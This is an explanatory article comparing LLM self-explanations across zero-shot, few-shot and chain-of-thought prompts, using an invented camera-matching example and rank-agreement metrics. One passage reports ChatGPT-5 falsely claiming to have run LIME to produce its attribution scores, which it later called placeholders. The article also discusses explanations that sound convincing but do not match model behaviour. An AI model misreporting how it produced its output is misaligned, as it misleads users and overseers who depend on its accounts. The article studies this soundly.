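# Robustness of Language-Model Self-Explanations Across Prompting Strategies

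## Self-explanations and the three ways of prompting for them

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People now use these models to make judgements, such as whether a film review is favourable, whether a request is risky, or whether two database records describe the same product. They can also ask the model to explain its answer. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, call the result a self-explanation, because the same model writes both the answer and the justification. Chat models often explain their answers without being asked, but here the term covers only explanations requested in a prompt, the text that a user or developer sends to the model.

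A model can explain the same answer differently when the prompt changes. How much the explanations differ is a separate question from whether any of them matches what led the model to the answer.

### Five forms of explanation for one answer

In the invented example used throughout, a model receives two shop listings and has to decide whether they describe the same camera. Database researchers call this task entity resolution.

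| Field | Listing A (invented) | Listing B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | Solva 50 | Solva 70 |
| Brand | Halden | Halden Optics |
| Price | $640 | $710 |
| Sensor | 36 mm wide | 24 mm wide |
| Resolution | 24 megapixels | 24.2 megapixels |

The model answers "no", meaning that these are different products. Each of the five fields is a feature, which is a part of the input that an explanation can name. In running text, the features are usually single words. A self-explanation of the "no" can take several forms.

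| Form | What the model might write for the invented pair |
|---|---|
| Attribution: a score or rank for every feature | Model name 0.9, brand 0.6, price 0.5, sensor 0.3, resolution 0.1 |
| Top-k features, here with k = 3 | Model name, brand, price |
| Counterfactual: an edit that would change the answer | With "Solva 50" as the model name in listing B, the answer would be "yes" |
| Free text | The listings show two different models from what seems to be one maker |
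| Reasoning before the answer | The model names differ. The sensors differ in width too. So the answer is "no" |

The form of a self-explanation can change its content. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, asked ChatGPT to judge film reviews and to score every word from −1 to 1. A second prompt asked only for the three most significant words. For one review, ChatGPT listed "rhythms", "experience" and "watch". When it scored every word of the same review, it gave "watch" 0.4, below "inside" (0.6), "film" (0.5) and "subject" (0.5), so "watch" would have missed the top three.

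Two forms of self-explanation sometimes agree. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a review that raises hopes for a film and then adds "Alas, these are only hints." Llama 3-8B, a small open model from Meta, labelled the review negative and picked that sentence as the most important phrase. In a separate chat, the researchers asked for a minimal rewrite that would flip the label, and the model changed the same sentence.

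Reasoning that comes before the answer can shape it, because a model generates each token from all the text that precedes it. A list of features that follows the answer can only describe it, but asking for the list may still affect the answer, because the request is in the prompt from the start. Huang and colleagues measured 92% accuracy when ChatGPT only classified the reviews, 88% when it classified and then scored the words, and 85% when it scored the words first. They used 100 sentences, so the gap between 92% and 88% is four reviews, which is only weak evidence that the request affects the answer.

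### Explanations from outside the model

The older way to explain a model's answer is a post-hoc explanation, which comes from a separate procedure that changes the input many times and records the model's answer each time. It does not use anything the model might write about itself. This method is often the main option for commercial models because, as *RoPE-LIME* (2026) points out, customers who can reach a model only through an online interface cannot inspect its internal gradients.

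Occlusion is the simplest such procedure. It deletes one feature, queries the model again and takes the drop in the model's confidence as that feature's score:

score(feature) = confidence(full input) − confidence(input without the feature)

For the invented camera pair, that means six calls, one with the full listings and five with a different field missing each time. But a model may still answer "no" whichever field is removed, because the other four still support that answer, and then every score is zero. LIME, a widely used alternative, therefore deletes random groups of features and fits a linear regression to the answers; each feature's coefficient is its score. SHAP, which is based on game theory, averages a feature's effect over many orders of adding features to the input.

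All this takes calls. The standard LIME software makes 5,000 queries by default. Huang and colleagues cut that to ten per token, which still came to 183 on average and about 20 minutes for each explanation. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, worked out the bill for an economical version of SHAP on loan applications with 21 features:

calls per case ≈ T × (M + 1) × B = 4 × 22 × 5 = 440

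T is the number of random orders, M is the number of features, and B is the number of background examples that supply stand-in values for missing features. The SHAP variant used here needs 440 calls per application, or 110,000 for a sample of 250. Another variant would have needed about 2,205 calls per application.

Self-explanations are appealing mainly because they require little computation. The model can explain its answer in the same call that produces it, or in one further call if the request comes later. It writes more text than a bare "yes" or "no", but this still takes far less computation than explanation methods that call the model many times.

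An occlusion score of 0.3 means that the model's confidence fell by 0.3 when the feature was removed. When the model writes the score itself, however, we don't know how it arrived at the number. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, the study closest to the camera example, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) told models what kind of explanation to produce but deliberately did not specify how to compute it. They then asked three models how they had arrived at their scores and collected 20 replies from each. Claude-4.6-Sonnet consistently described a rule of thumb in which it compared the two records field by field and gave higher scores to the disagreements that mattered most. ChatGPT-5 mostly claimed to have run LIME, though in several replies it admitted that the numbers were "illustrative placeholders". Llama-3.1-8B named different methods from one record to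 the next.

These replies are also self-explanations, so they cannot establish what the models did. But ChatGPT-5's claim is clearly false, because LIME works by querying a model repeatedly, and a single reply contains no such queries.

### Zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts

The names of the first two prompt types come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A "shot" is a solved example inside the prompt, so a zero-shot prompt only describes the task, while a few-shot prompt also includes some solved examples, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments. Many papers call the few-shot method in-context learning, although neither type of prompt changes the model's weights.

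For the invented cameras, a zero-shot prompt could read:

> Do these two listings describe the same camera? Answer yes or no. Then rank the five fields by their influence on your answer. [Listing A] [Listing B]

A few-shot prompt puts worked cases in front of the same request:

> Example 1: [two listings for one camera]. Answer: yes. Ranking: model name, resolution, sensor, brand, price. [More examples.] Now do the same for these two listings. [Listing A] [Listing B]

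Teofili and colleagues use ten examples, five pairs of records that match and five that don't, each with a finished attribution and counterfactual. The examples show the model how to match records and also give it a pattern to copy when it writes its explanations.

A chain-of-thought prompt asks for the steps:

> Compare these two listings step by step and write out your reasoning. Then answer yes or no, and rank the five fields by their influence on your answer. [Listing A] [Listing B]

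*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) defines a chain of thought as a coherent series of intermediate reasoning steps that lead to the final answer. The method became popular because it improved answers, not because people needed explanations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a rise in accuracy from 16% to 47% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

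The three types overlap. The original chain-of-thought prompts were few-shot prompts whose examples spelled out the reasoning. Later work got similar steps from an instruction with no examples, which *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) describes as eliciting the reasoning "for free". Teofili and colleagues put the solved examples in one prompt and the request for steps in another, and the invented example does the same.

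Reasoning models make zero-shot and chain-of-thought prompting even harder to separate, because developers train them to write a chain of thought before every answer, whatever the prompt contains. The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says* reports OpenAI's advice to leave "think step by step" out of prompts for its o-series models. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 2*, found that such requests gave reasoning models only marginal gains and took 20 to 80% more time. Some experiments control reasoning through a model setting. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, ran GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and at low, medium and high effort. Comparing zero-shot with chain-of-thought prompts on such a model means little unless the researchers also report the setting, since the "zero-shot" answer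 may rest on long reasoning that the user never sees.

### Stability, faithfulness and plausibility

People ask at least three different things of an explanation, and "good" tends to cover all of them.

- **Stability** is how little an explanation changes when the prompt or the run changes and the input does not.
- **Faithfulness** is how well an explanation matches what actually drives the model's answer. An "accurate" explanation, in what follows, is a faithful one.
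- **Plausibility** is how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful.

An explanation can have any one of these without the other two. Suppose that, in a variant of the invented example, price alone determines the model's answer, which is "no" whenever the prices differ.

An explanation that puts resolution first under every prompt and in every run is stable, but it is wrong about the model. Few people would believe it either, since 24 megapixels could easily be 24.2 rounded down.

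If only one prompt produces a ranking with price first, that ranking is still faithful, but it is unstable. A shopper would also find it odd, because shops often charge different prices for the same camera.

In the final case, the explanation from one prompt ranks the model name first and the explanation from the next ranks the sensor first. The first ranking is plausible because most people would give the model name as the reason, but nothing else supports it.

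A self-explanation can agree with human judgment, or stay the same when repeated, without accurately reflecting what the model's output depends on. Randl and colleagues compared self-explanations from three small models with passages that human annotators had marked as important in food-recall notices and film reviews. The phrases the models picked correlated with the human choices but did not fully track the models' own decisions. Pawar and colleagues found a prompt that made repeated explanations much more alike, but they warn that a model may return the same ranking every time while its output depends more strongly on other features.

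Faithfulness also does not depend on whether the answer is right. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can get an answer wrong and still give a faithful account of how it got there. If the two listings were in fact for one camera at two prices, a faithful "I answered no because of the price" would help an engineer find the cause of the error. The danger is a convincing explanation that does not match the model's behaviour, because it gives the reader no reason to look further. Researchers check for that match by changing the input and observing the answer.

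### Three rankings of the same answer

Back to the original invented pair, with no assumption about what drives the answer. The model answers "no" under all three prompts. Its rankings differ:

| Rank | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model name | Model name | Model name |
| 2 | Brand | Sensor | Sensor |
| 3 | Price | Price | Resolution |
| 4 | Sensor | Resolution | Brand |
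| 5 | Resolution | Brand | Price |

Model name ranks first with every prompt, but the order below it varies. Brand ranks second with the zero-shot prompt and last with the few-shot prompt. Price drops from third to last when the language model writes out its steps.

A user normally sees only one of these columns. Often a developer chose the prompt months earlier, and the user has never read it. Someone who maintains the shop's catalogue and sees the zero-shot ranking might decide that "Halden" and "Halden Optics" are confusing the model, and spend a week standardising brand names. With the few-shot ranking, the same person would leave the brands alone and check the sensor data. Each column looks reasonable and the answer is "no" in every column, so the user can't tell that another prompt would have given a different order.

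Madsen and colleagues argue that a model should give faithful explanations under all natural variations of the prompt, because regular users may not be critical of the explanations they receive. They test six prompt patterns and consider it a significant problem if the explanations are unfaithful under even one. This standard is demanding, but it seems right for a person who cannot choose the prompt.

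The disagreement would prove that at least two of the rankings are wrong if the model reached its "no" in the same way each time. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) relies on similar reasoning. If a model's state stays fixed and only the framing changes, a faithful report should not change, but the self-reports of all four models in the study did. Prompts for camera listings are a harder case because, as Huang and colleagues point out, a model's output depends on both its weights and its prompt, so a new prompt effectively makes a new model. The few-shot examples may have led the model to rely on the sensor, in which case the zero-shot and few-shot rankings could both be faithful, each to its own run. Only tests of the model's behaviour under each prompt can show whether this happened.

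## How agreement between two explanations is measured

An agreement measure gives a single number for how similar two explanations of the same answer are. The same pair of explanations can be close on one measure and far apart on another.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists when they would say that two explanations of one prediction disagree. Twenty-one cited a difference in the top features, 18 a difference in the order of those features, and 19 a difference in direction, such as a bankruptcy counting towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in the other. Hardly anyone compared the scores, because 24 of the 25 thought that scores from different methods were not comparable. Self-explanations have a similar problem, since nothing fixes the scale on which a model writes its numbers. Teofili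 and colleagues compare ranks across prompts because absolute scores are more likely to change.

### Full rankings

Kendall's tau compares two rankings one pair of features at a time. A pair is concordant if the same feature ranks higher in both rankings, and discordant if the order is reversed.

tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, n is the number of features, and the denominator is the total number of pairs. Tau ranges from −1 for exactly reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, and averages 0 for unrelated rankings. The five fields of the invented camera listings make ten pairs, which are counted below for the zero-shot and few-shot rankings.

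| Pair of fields | Ahead in zero-shot | Ahead in few-shot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name, brand | Model name | Model name | Concordant |
| Model name, price | Model name | Model name | Concordant |
| Model name, sensor | Model name | Model name | Concordant |
| Model name, resolution | Model name | Model name | Concordant |
| Brand, price | Brand | Price | Discordant |
| Brand, sensor | Brand | Sensor | Discordant |
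| Brand, resolution | Brand | Resolution | Discordant |
| Price, sensor | Price | Sensor | Discordant |
| Price, resolution | Price | Price | Concordant |
| Sensor, resolution | Sensor | Sensor | Concordant |

Six pairs are concordant and four are discordant, so tau is (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2. The zero-shot and chain-of-thought rankings have the same counts, so their tau is also 0.2. The few-shot and chain-of-thought rankings have eight concordant pairs and two discordant pairs, so their tau is 0.6.

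Four of the six concordant pairs in the table involve the model name. Among the other four fields, only two of the six pairs are concordant, which gives a tau of −0.33. The zero-shot and few-shot explanations therefore agree on where the model name ranks but mostly disagree on the order of the other fields.

Some papers report the share of concordant pairs instead. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) calls this pairwise rank agreement and takes it, along with five other measures, from Krishna and colleagues. For the table above, the share is 0.6 and tau is 0.2. The two numbers carry the same information, since tau is twice the share minus one, although 0.6 sounds much better.

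Spearman's correlation, the other common choice, uses the distance between a feature's two ranks, d:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Rho has the same range as tau. Between the zero-shot and few-shot rankings, brand moves three places, sensor two and resolution one. The squares of these moves add up to 14, so rho is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. Rho is 0.2 between zero-shot and chain-of-thought, and 0.7 between few-shot and chain-of-thought. Because the moves are squared, one feature that moves a long way lowers rho more than several that move one place each.

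With tau, a swap between ranks four and five costs as much as a swap between ranks one and two, although most readers care far more about the top of the list. Rank-biased overlap is a measure that puts more weight on the top. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use it to compare repeated runs of SHAP on the same prediction. The calculation takes the share of features that the two rankings have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on (A₁, A₂, A₃ ...), and gives each depth less weight than the one before:

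overlap = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + ... + pⁿ⁻¹Aₙ) + pⁿAₙ, with p = 1 − 1/n

Identical rankings score 1. The camera rankings score 0.85, 0.81 and 0.93, in the same order as before. These scores are less impressive than they look, because random orders of five features would average 0.67, since the rankings always share all five features by the last depth.

### Short lists

Many explanations name only a few features. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), a study of credit decisions, asked models in one condition for the four most important features, because explanations to borrowers usually give only a few reasons. In another condition, it asked for a complete ranking. It compared the short lists mainly by their overlap and used Kendall's tau only for the complete rankings.

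The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features in both lists by the number in either:

Jaccard = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index runs from 0 for lists that share nothing to 1 for lists with the same members. The zero-shot top three (model name, brand, price) and the few-shot top three (model name, sensor, price) share two of four distinct fields, so the index is 0.5. Zero-shot and chain-of-thought share only the model name out of five distinct fields, which gives 0.2. Few-shot and chain-of-thought give 0.5. Krishna and colleagues instead divide the number of shared features by the list length, k, and call the result feature agreement. Two shared fields in lists of three then give 0.67 rather than 0.5, so researchers have to state which formula they used.

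Order makes no difference to the Jaccard index. Suppose that the zero-shot prompt runs a second time and returns price, model name and brand, where the first run returned model name, brand and price. The index is 1, yet every position holds a different field. Pawar and colleagues measure this kind of change with positional instability:

positional instability = positions whose feature changes on a rerun / k

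Positional instability is 0 when every position keeps its feature and 1 when none does. The invented rerun therefore scores 1, which is harsh given that one field moved up and pushed the other two down. The measure is most useful alongside the Jaccard index. When both are high, the model keeps naming the same features but in a different order.

Pawar and colleagues also measured separately which features different models' explanations had in common and how similarly they ordered those features. Of their two tasks, the one with less overlap between the feature lists had more agreement on order.

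### Counterfactuals and free text

A counterfactual explanation has no ranking, so Teofili and colleagues compare counterfactuals as text. They turn each one into a vector with one entry per word and weight the entries by TF-IDF, which combines how often a word occurs in the text with how rare it is across the collection:

weight(word) = occurrences in this text × log(number of texts / number of texts with the word)

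The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cosine = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

With TF-IDF weights, the cosine similarity of two explanations ranges from 0, when they share no words, to 1, when they use the same words in the same proportions.

A counterfactual shares most of its text with the input, so two counterfactuals can score as similar even when they make different edits. In the invented example, suppose that the zero-shot counterfactual changes listing B's model name to "Solva 50", while the few-shot one changes its sensor to "36 mm wide". The two explanations give different reasons for the "no". But each rewritten listing has ten words and numbers, and eight of them are the same, so the cosine of the plain word counts is 0.8. If listing A is included, it rises to 0.94. TF-IDF lowers the weight of words such as "megapixels", which appear in every camera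 listing, but the shared terms "Halden" and "$710" are rare and keep a high weight. It would be safer to compare only the edits, first taking the Jaccard index of the edited fields (0 here) and then checking whether the new values match in any field that both counterfactuals edit.

For free text, researchers can use embeddings, which are vectors that a separate neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Similarity is again measured by the cosine, which can now range from −1 to 1. Paraphrases such as "the sensors differ" and "the chips are not the same size" can score as similar even though they share few words. But "the listings differ in model name" and "the listings differ in sensor width" will usually score as similar too, since both describe differences between two listings. To check whether two explanations cite the same feature, it makes more sense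 to extract the features named in each text and compare the two lists.

### An attribution against a counterfactual

Teofili and colleagues add two measures for a different comparison, between an attribution and a counterfactual that the model writes under the same prompt. If the attribution says that the model name matters most, one would expect the counterfactual to edit the model name. The first measure is the share of the total attribution score that falls on the edited features, and the second is the share of the edited features that are in the top k:

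attribution share = sum of scores of edited features / sum of all scores

top-k overlap = |edited features ∩ top-k features| / |edited features|

Both measures run from 0 to 1 as long as no score is negative. With scores from −1 to 1, such as those Huang and colleagues asked for, positive and negative values would cancel in the sums, so it is better to use absolute values.

The five scores in the invented attribution add up to 2.4, including 0.9 for the model name and 0.3 for the sensor. A counterfactual that edits only the model name has an attribution share of 0.9/2.4, or 0.38, and a top-3 overlap of 1. If it also edits the sensor, the share rises to 0.5 and the overlap falls to 0.5. A counterfactual that rewrites all five fields has an attribution share of 1, although it doesn't show which field mattered. The attribution share therefore needs to be reported with the number of edited features.

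### Chance, ties and missing items

Some overlap happens by chance. If two lists each contain k features chosen at random from the same n, each feature in the first list has a k/n chance of being in the second, so the lists share k²/n features on average. For the top three of five camera fields, that is 1.8 out of 3. In the advisor task of Pawar and colleagues, where a model picks a financial advisor for a client and names three of 18 client fields, the average is 0.5 out of 3.

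The meaning of a Jaccard value thus depends on how many features there are to choose from. Two random lists of three features reach 0.5 or more in 70% of cases when there are five to choose from, and in about 6% when there are 18. With five features, the two lists must share at least one, so the 0.2 for zero-shot and chain-of-thought is the lowest value possible.

Kuncheva's index corrects for this. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) names it and the Jaccard index as the two most widely accepted measures for top-k lists. With r for the number of shared features, the formula is:

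index = (rn − k²) / (k(n − k))

The index is 0 when the overlap is exactly what chance would give and 1 when the lists have the same members. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) used both measures to check whether a medical model kept selecting the same features when its training data varied. The camera rankings come out like this:

| Measure | Zero-shot and few-shot | Zero-shot and chain-of-thought | Few-shot and chain-of-thought | Average for random rankings |
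|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Top-3 Jaccard | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Top-3 Kuncheva | 0.17 | −0.67 | 0.17 | 0 |

On average, the three top-3 lists overlap slightly less than random lists would.

Two unrelated rankings can have a high tau by chance, even though tau averages 0 over random rankings. Of the 120 possible orders of five features, 49 have a tau of at least 0.2 with any given ranking, and 14 have at least 0.6. With three features, one random order in six matches perfectly. Tau values from such short rankings are therefore informative only as averages over many inputs.

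Hwang and colleagues use a stricter baseline than pure chance, which they set by mildly shuffling one ranking many times. They then count how often two runs of SHAP differ by more than this baseline. On a large credit dataset, differences between the top-3 lists exceeded it in 10 to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and the sampling method. The plain distance between the score vectors exceeded its own baseline in roughly 0% of comparisons. When features have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in those scores can reorder them.

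Self-explanations often contain equal or nearly equal scores. The reviews in the study by Huang and colleagues averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used an average of only 2.72 different scores per review when it scored the words before answering, and 5.69 when it answered first. Huang and colleagues broke ties at random when they needed to rank the words. In the camera example, suppose the few-shot prompt had given sensor, price and resolution the same score, between those of the model name and brand. Tau with the zero-shot ranking could then range from −0.2 to 0.4, depending on how the tie was broken. The variant tau-b leaves tied pairs out of the count and adjusts the denominator, so it gives 0.12 however the tie would be broken.

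If all the scores in an explanation are equal, there is no ranking and the correlation is undefined. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026), which compares SHAP with the explanations of eight language models for ratings of teaching quality, excludes such cases. This has little effect there because it removes only two to four of 1,230 classroom transcripts per model. With short lists and coarse scores, a study may lose much of its data this way.

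The same work found that models sometimes return fewer items than requested. The lists should have averaged 9.93 sentences, but those from Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model, averaged 9.29. A missing item lowers the Jaccard index just as a different item would.

### A fair comparison of two prompts

Computing agreement between prompts requires explanations that use the same names for the same features. If one prompt produces "sensor", another "sensor width" and a third "36 mm versus 24 mm", a program that matches strings will count three features. Pawar and colleagues compared a prompt that let models name features freely with an otherwise matched prompt that supplied a fixed list of names. With fixed names, positional instability fell from 0.929 to 0.235 in the advisor task, and from 0.858 to 0.240 in a task where models rated how risky a user's prompt was. Free naming made almost every position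 look different on a rerun. Much of that difference was presumably paraphrase, but a fixed list also limits what the model can name, so some of the drop may reflect a real change in the explanations.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports the same effect for answers. It tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and traced much of the models' apparent sensitivity to prompts to scoring methods that missed synonyms and paraphrases. The variation shrank substantially when another language model judged whether the answers were right.

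Researchers should next check whether the two prompts produced the same answer. If the zero-shot prompt leads to "no" and the few-shot prompt to "yes", the explanations ought to differ because they explain different answers. This happens often enough to matter. When Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT name the top words before answering, its accuracy fell from 92% to 80%, so at least 12 of the 100 answers changed. Researchers should compute agreement on the cases where the answers match. They should also report the share of answers that changed, because the remaining cases are probably easier.

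Low agreement between explanations from two prompts may not be caused by the prompts, since a model can give two different explanations when the same prompt runs twice. Researchers usually try to prevent this by using a temperature of 0, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. In theory this makes the output the same every time, as *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) explains, but in practice it can still vary because the hardware runs many calculations concurrently. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that users cannot set a temperature for GPT-5. In that paper's three runs of GPT-5 with the same few-shot prompt, the success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed for ten of the 43 requirements.

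Individual outputs can therefore change even when the average is steady. Teofili and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and ran every experiment five times, and their metrics varied by less than 5% of the mean from run to run. This suggests that the averages are stable, but it doesn't show how much the explanation of a single pair of listings changed.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures variation between reruns separately from variation between wordings. It puts each survey question to a model ten times in the same words with different random seeds, and then in 30 different wordings at temperature 0. When a model gives fewer than two valid replies, the rerun variation is treated as undefined rather than zero, so that refusals are not counted as perfect stability. Without repeated runs, the measured effect of a prompt includes some noise, so *Brittlebench* (2026)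 treats its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), this noise, measured by sampling repeatedly from the same model, accounted for 10 to 34% of the variance in outputs. Creative writing probably leaves more room for variation than a ranking of five fields does, so the figure may not carry over.

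For explanations, the calculation can be simple. Run each prompt five times on the same input, which gives ten pairs of runs within each prompt and 25 pairs across two prompts. Then subtract the agreement across prompts from the average agreement within them:

prompt effect = (agreement within prompt 1 + agreement within prompt 2) / 2 − agreement across prompts

Suppose, again hypothetically, that mean tau is 0.7 among the zero-shot runs, 0.5 among the few-shot runs and 0.2 across the two. Average agreement within prompts is 0.6, so the prompt effect is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If the runs within each prompt also agreed at only 0.2, the effect would be zero, and switching prompts would change the explanation no more than rerunning the same prompt. One input is too few to support either conclusion, and Hwang and colleagues caution that the ten pairs from five runs are not independent, because each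 run appears in four of them.

The three camera rankings come from one run each, and a second zero-shot run might have ranked brand last, as the few-shot run did.

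## How explanations change with the prompt

A new prompt can change a model's self-explanation by changing how the model describes its decision or by changing how it makes the decision. A reader who sees only the explanations can't tell which happened.

A few changes to a prompt can affect only the explanation, but most can affect the decision as well.

### Answering first or explaining first

The order of the answer and the feature scores can change both the explanation and the decision. If the answer comes first, the model generates its explanation from a text that already includes the answer, and may pick features that support it. If the scores come first, they can influence the answer.

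Huang and colleagues tried both orders in 2023, when hardly anyone had studied attributions that a language model writes about itself. One of their film reviews praises a "wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier". ChatGPT scored some of its words like this:

| Word | Scores before the answer | Scores after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| deserves | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| portrait | 0.5 | 0.7 |
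| soldier | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| conflicted | −0.5 | 0.8 |

"Conflicted" has a negative score in one explanation and is among the strongest positive words in the other. ChatGPT may have called the review positive and then scored every word to fit that verdict, but the two prompts also differ in wording. The answer-first prompt asked for each word's importance "to your classification", while the scores-first prompt asked for each word's importance before it mentioned any classification. A word with a negative tone can still contribute to a positive verdict, so the wording may account for part of the change.

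For another review, ChatGPT named the same top three words in the same sequence whether it listed the words or answered first. Only its stated confidence in the verdict differed, at 0.9 when it listed the words first and 0.8 when it answered first.

The order may also have affected the answers. When ChatGPT scored every word, its accuracy was three points higher if it answered before explaining (88% against 85%). The gap was the same (83% against 80%) when it named only the most important words, whose number depended on the length of the review. Each gap is only three reviews out of 100, and both formats used the same reviews, so the second result does not independently confirm the first. Huang and colleagues suggest that scores for individual words can't represent the reasoning behind a judgement of sentiment, so a model that has to base its answer on them does worse. This would explain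 why writing the scores first did not help as a chain of thought often does.

They also argue that each prompt in effect makes a different model, so they do not compare the explanations from the two orders with each other. That is reasonable for judging whether an explanation is faithful, but a user who wants to know whether another prompt would have changed the explanation still needs the comparison.

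### When the request for an explanation arrives

Asking a model to explain its answer can affect the answer, even when the explanation comes second. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found signs of this in code review. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whether a piece of code met a written requirement. Their material covers more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one faulty program. One prompt asked for only "yes" or "no". Another also asked for a brief explanation after the verdict, and the longest asked for a verdict, an explanation and a corrected program.

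When the prompt also required explanations and corrections, the models misjudged correct code more often and reported faults that did not exist. This difference must come from the request itself, because all three prompts put the verdict first, before the models had written any explanation.

The longest prompt asks for an explanation and a fix only if the answer was "no", so two of its three steps assume a fault. This wording may push a model towards "no" when a neutral request to explain either answer would not. The experiment shows that the rest of the prompt can affect the answer even when the answer comes first, but it doesn't show that every request for an explanation makes a model stricter.

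It is safer to ask for the answer in one message and the explanation in the next, so that the request for an explanation can't affect the answer. This also lets a researcher check explanations against each other. Suppose the model has answered "no" for the invented cameras. The researcher copies the conversation at that point, then asks for scores in one copy and a ranking without scores in the other. Both explanations concern the same "no", so if they put the fields in different orders, at least one is wrong. The three original rankings could differ without any of them being wrong, because each came from a separate decision.

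However, the test can't replace a comparison of the three prompt types. A chain of thought can affect the answer only if it comes first. Solved examples in the second message would guide only the explanation, whereas those in an ordinary few-shot prompt also guide the decision.

If the researcher asks for the explanation in a new conversation instead, the model has no record of its earlier answer. It either answers again, perhaps differently, or explains an answer the researcher has pasted into the prompt. In the second case, it may justify an answer it would not have given.

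### Worked examples and written reasoning

The solved examples in a few-shot prompt can change how the model decides, but the model may also copy the pattern of the examples' explanations regardless of what drives its decision.

Comparing the model's rankings with the rankings in its examples can help detect copying. The invented few-shot prompt for the cameras contained an example that ranked model name first, followed by resolution, sensor, brand and price. Kendall's tau between that order and the model's ranking is 0 for the zero-shot prompt and 0.4 for the few-shot prompt, where seven of the ten pairs of fields are concordant. If explanations for many inputs moved towards the examples in this way, copying would be a plausible cause, but the model might also have learned from the examples to base its decisions on those fields.

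A further experiment could separate the two by shuffling only the rankings in the example explanations and keeping the example listings and their answers. If the model's rankings followed the shuffled ones while its answers stayed the same, the examples would be serving mainly as a template.

A chain-of-thought prompt affects both the answer and the scores, because the model writes its reasoning before either. The reasoning can also influence the scores directly. In the invented example, the language model writes that the model names and sensor widths differ, then starts its ranking with model name and sensor. It may have listed the fields in the order its reasoning mentioned them. Such a ranking is a fair summary of the written steps, but those steps may leave out something that influenced the answer.

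Pawar and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and ran GPT-5.4 at four reasoning settings, with the same client profiles and request for the top three features. On a scale from 0 to 1, the features named at different settings overlapped by 0.827 on average, and agreement on the order of shared features averaged 0.936. Across all pairs of models in the study, including the GPT-5.4 settings, the averages were 0.676 and 0.873. Changing how much GPT-5.4 reasoned therefore changed its explanations less than switching models typically did. Some of the remaining difference may come from clients for whom two settings led to different recommendations.

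### The reasons that a prompt allows

Before their main study, Pawar and colleagues compared 13 formats for the request itself. Every format described the same decision and asked for exactly three ranked features. The differences were these:

- **Markers:** numbers, letters or bullets.
- **Tone:** neutral, assertive, Socratic or analytical.
- **Layout:** plain text, text in sections, step-by-step text or strict JSON, a structured format that software can read.
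- **Disclosure:** three formats told the model about the evaluation.
- **Names:** twelve formats let the model name features freely, and one supplied a fixed list.

The format with fixed names gave the most reproducible explanations. Across reruns of the same prompt, it reduced positional instability from about 0.9 to about 0.24 in both tasks, so almost one position in four still changed. These figures don't measure how much an explanation changes when a developer replaces bullets with JSON, or a zero-shot prompt with a few-shot one.

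A list of permitted names mostly affects the explanation, but it can affect the decision too. In the advisor task, the names already appear as labels in the client's profile, so the list adds little information. In the risk task, the model sees a list that includes personal data, profanity, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and five other categories before it gives its score. The model can use the list as a checklist and may look for risks it might otherwise have overlooked. Pawar and colleagues measured only the explanations in this comparison, so their results would not show a change in the risk scores.

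Four other prompts prescribed a procedure for reaching the explanation. One had the model imagine changed inputs, and another had it break the decision into parts and then rank them. A third had it combine several attempts, and the fourth had it draft an explanation, criticise it and revise it. The effects varied across models and between the two tasks.

Free-text explanations also change when the prompt says what kinds of evidence to prefer. In *LEX-EC*, Harbison and Goel (2026) had GPT-4o-mini label students as high or low in extraversion from their course-forum introductions and justify each label. Their two prompts differed only in an instruction to prefer evidence from language, style and emotion over topics and demographic details. One person then sorted the justifications by the kind of evidence they cited.

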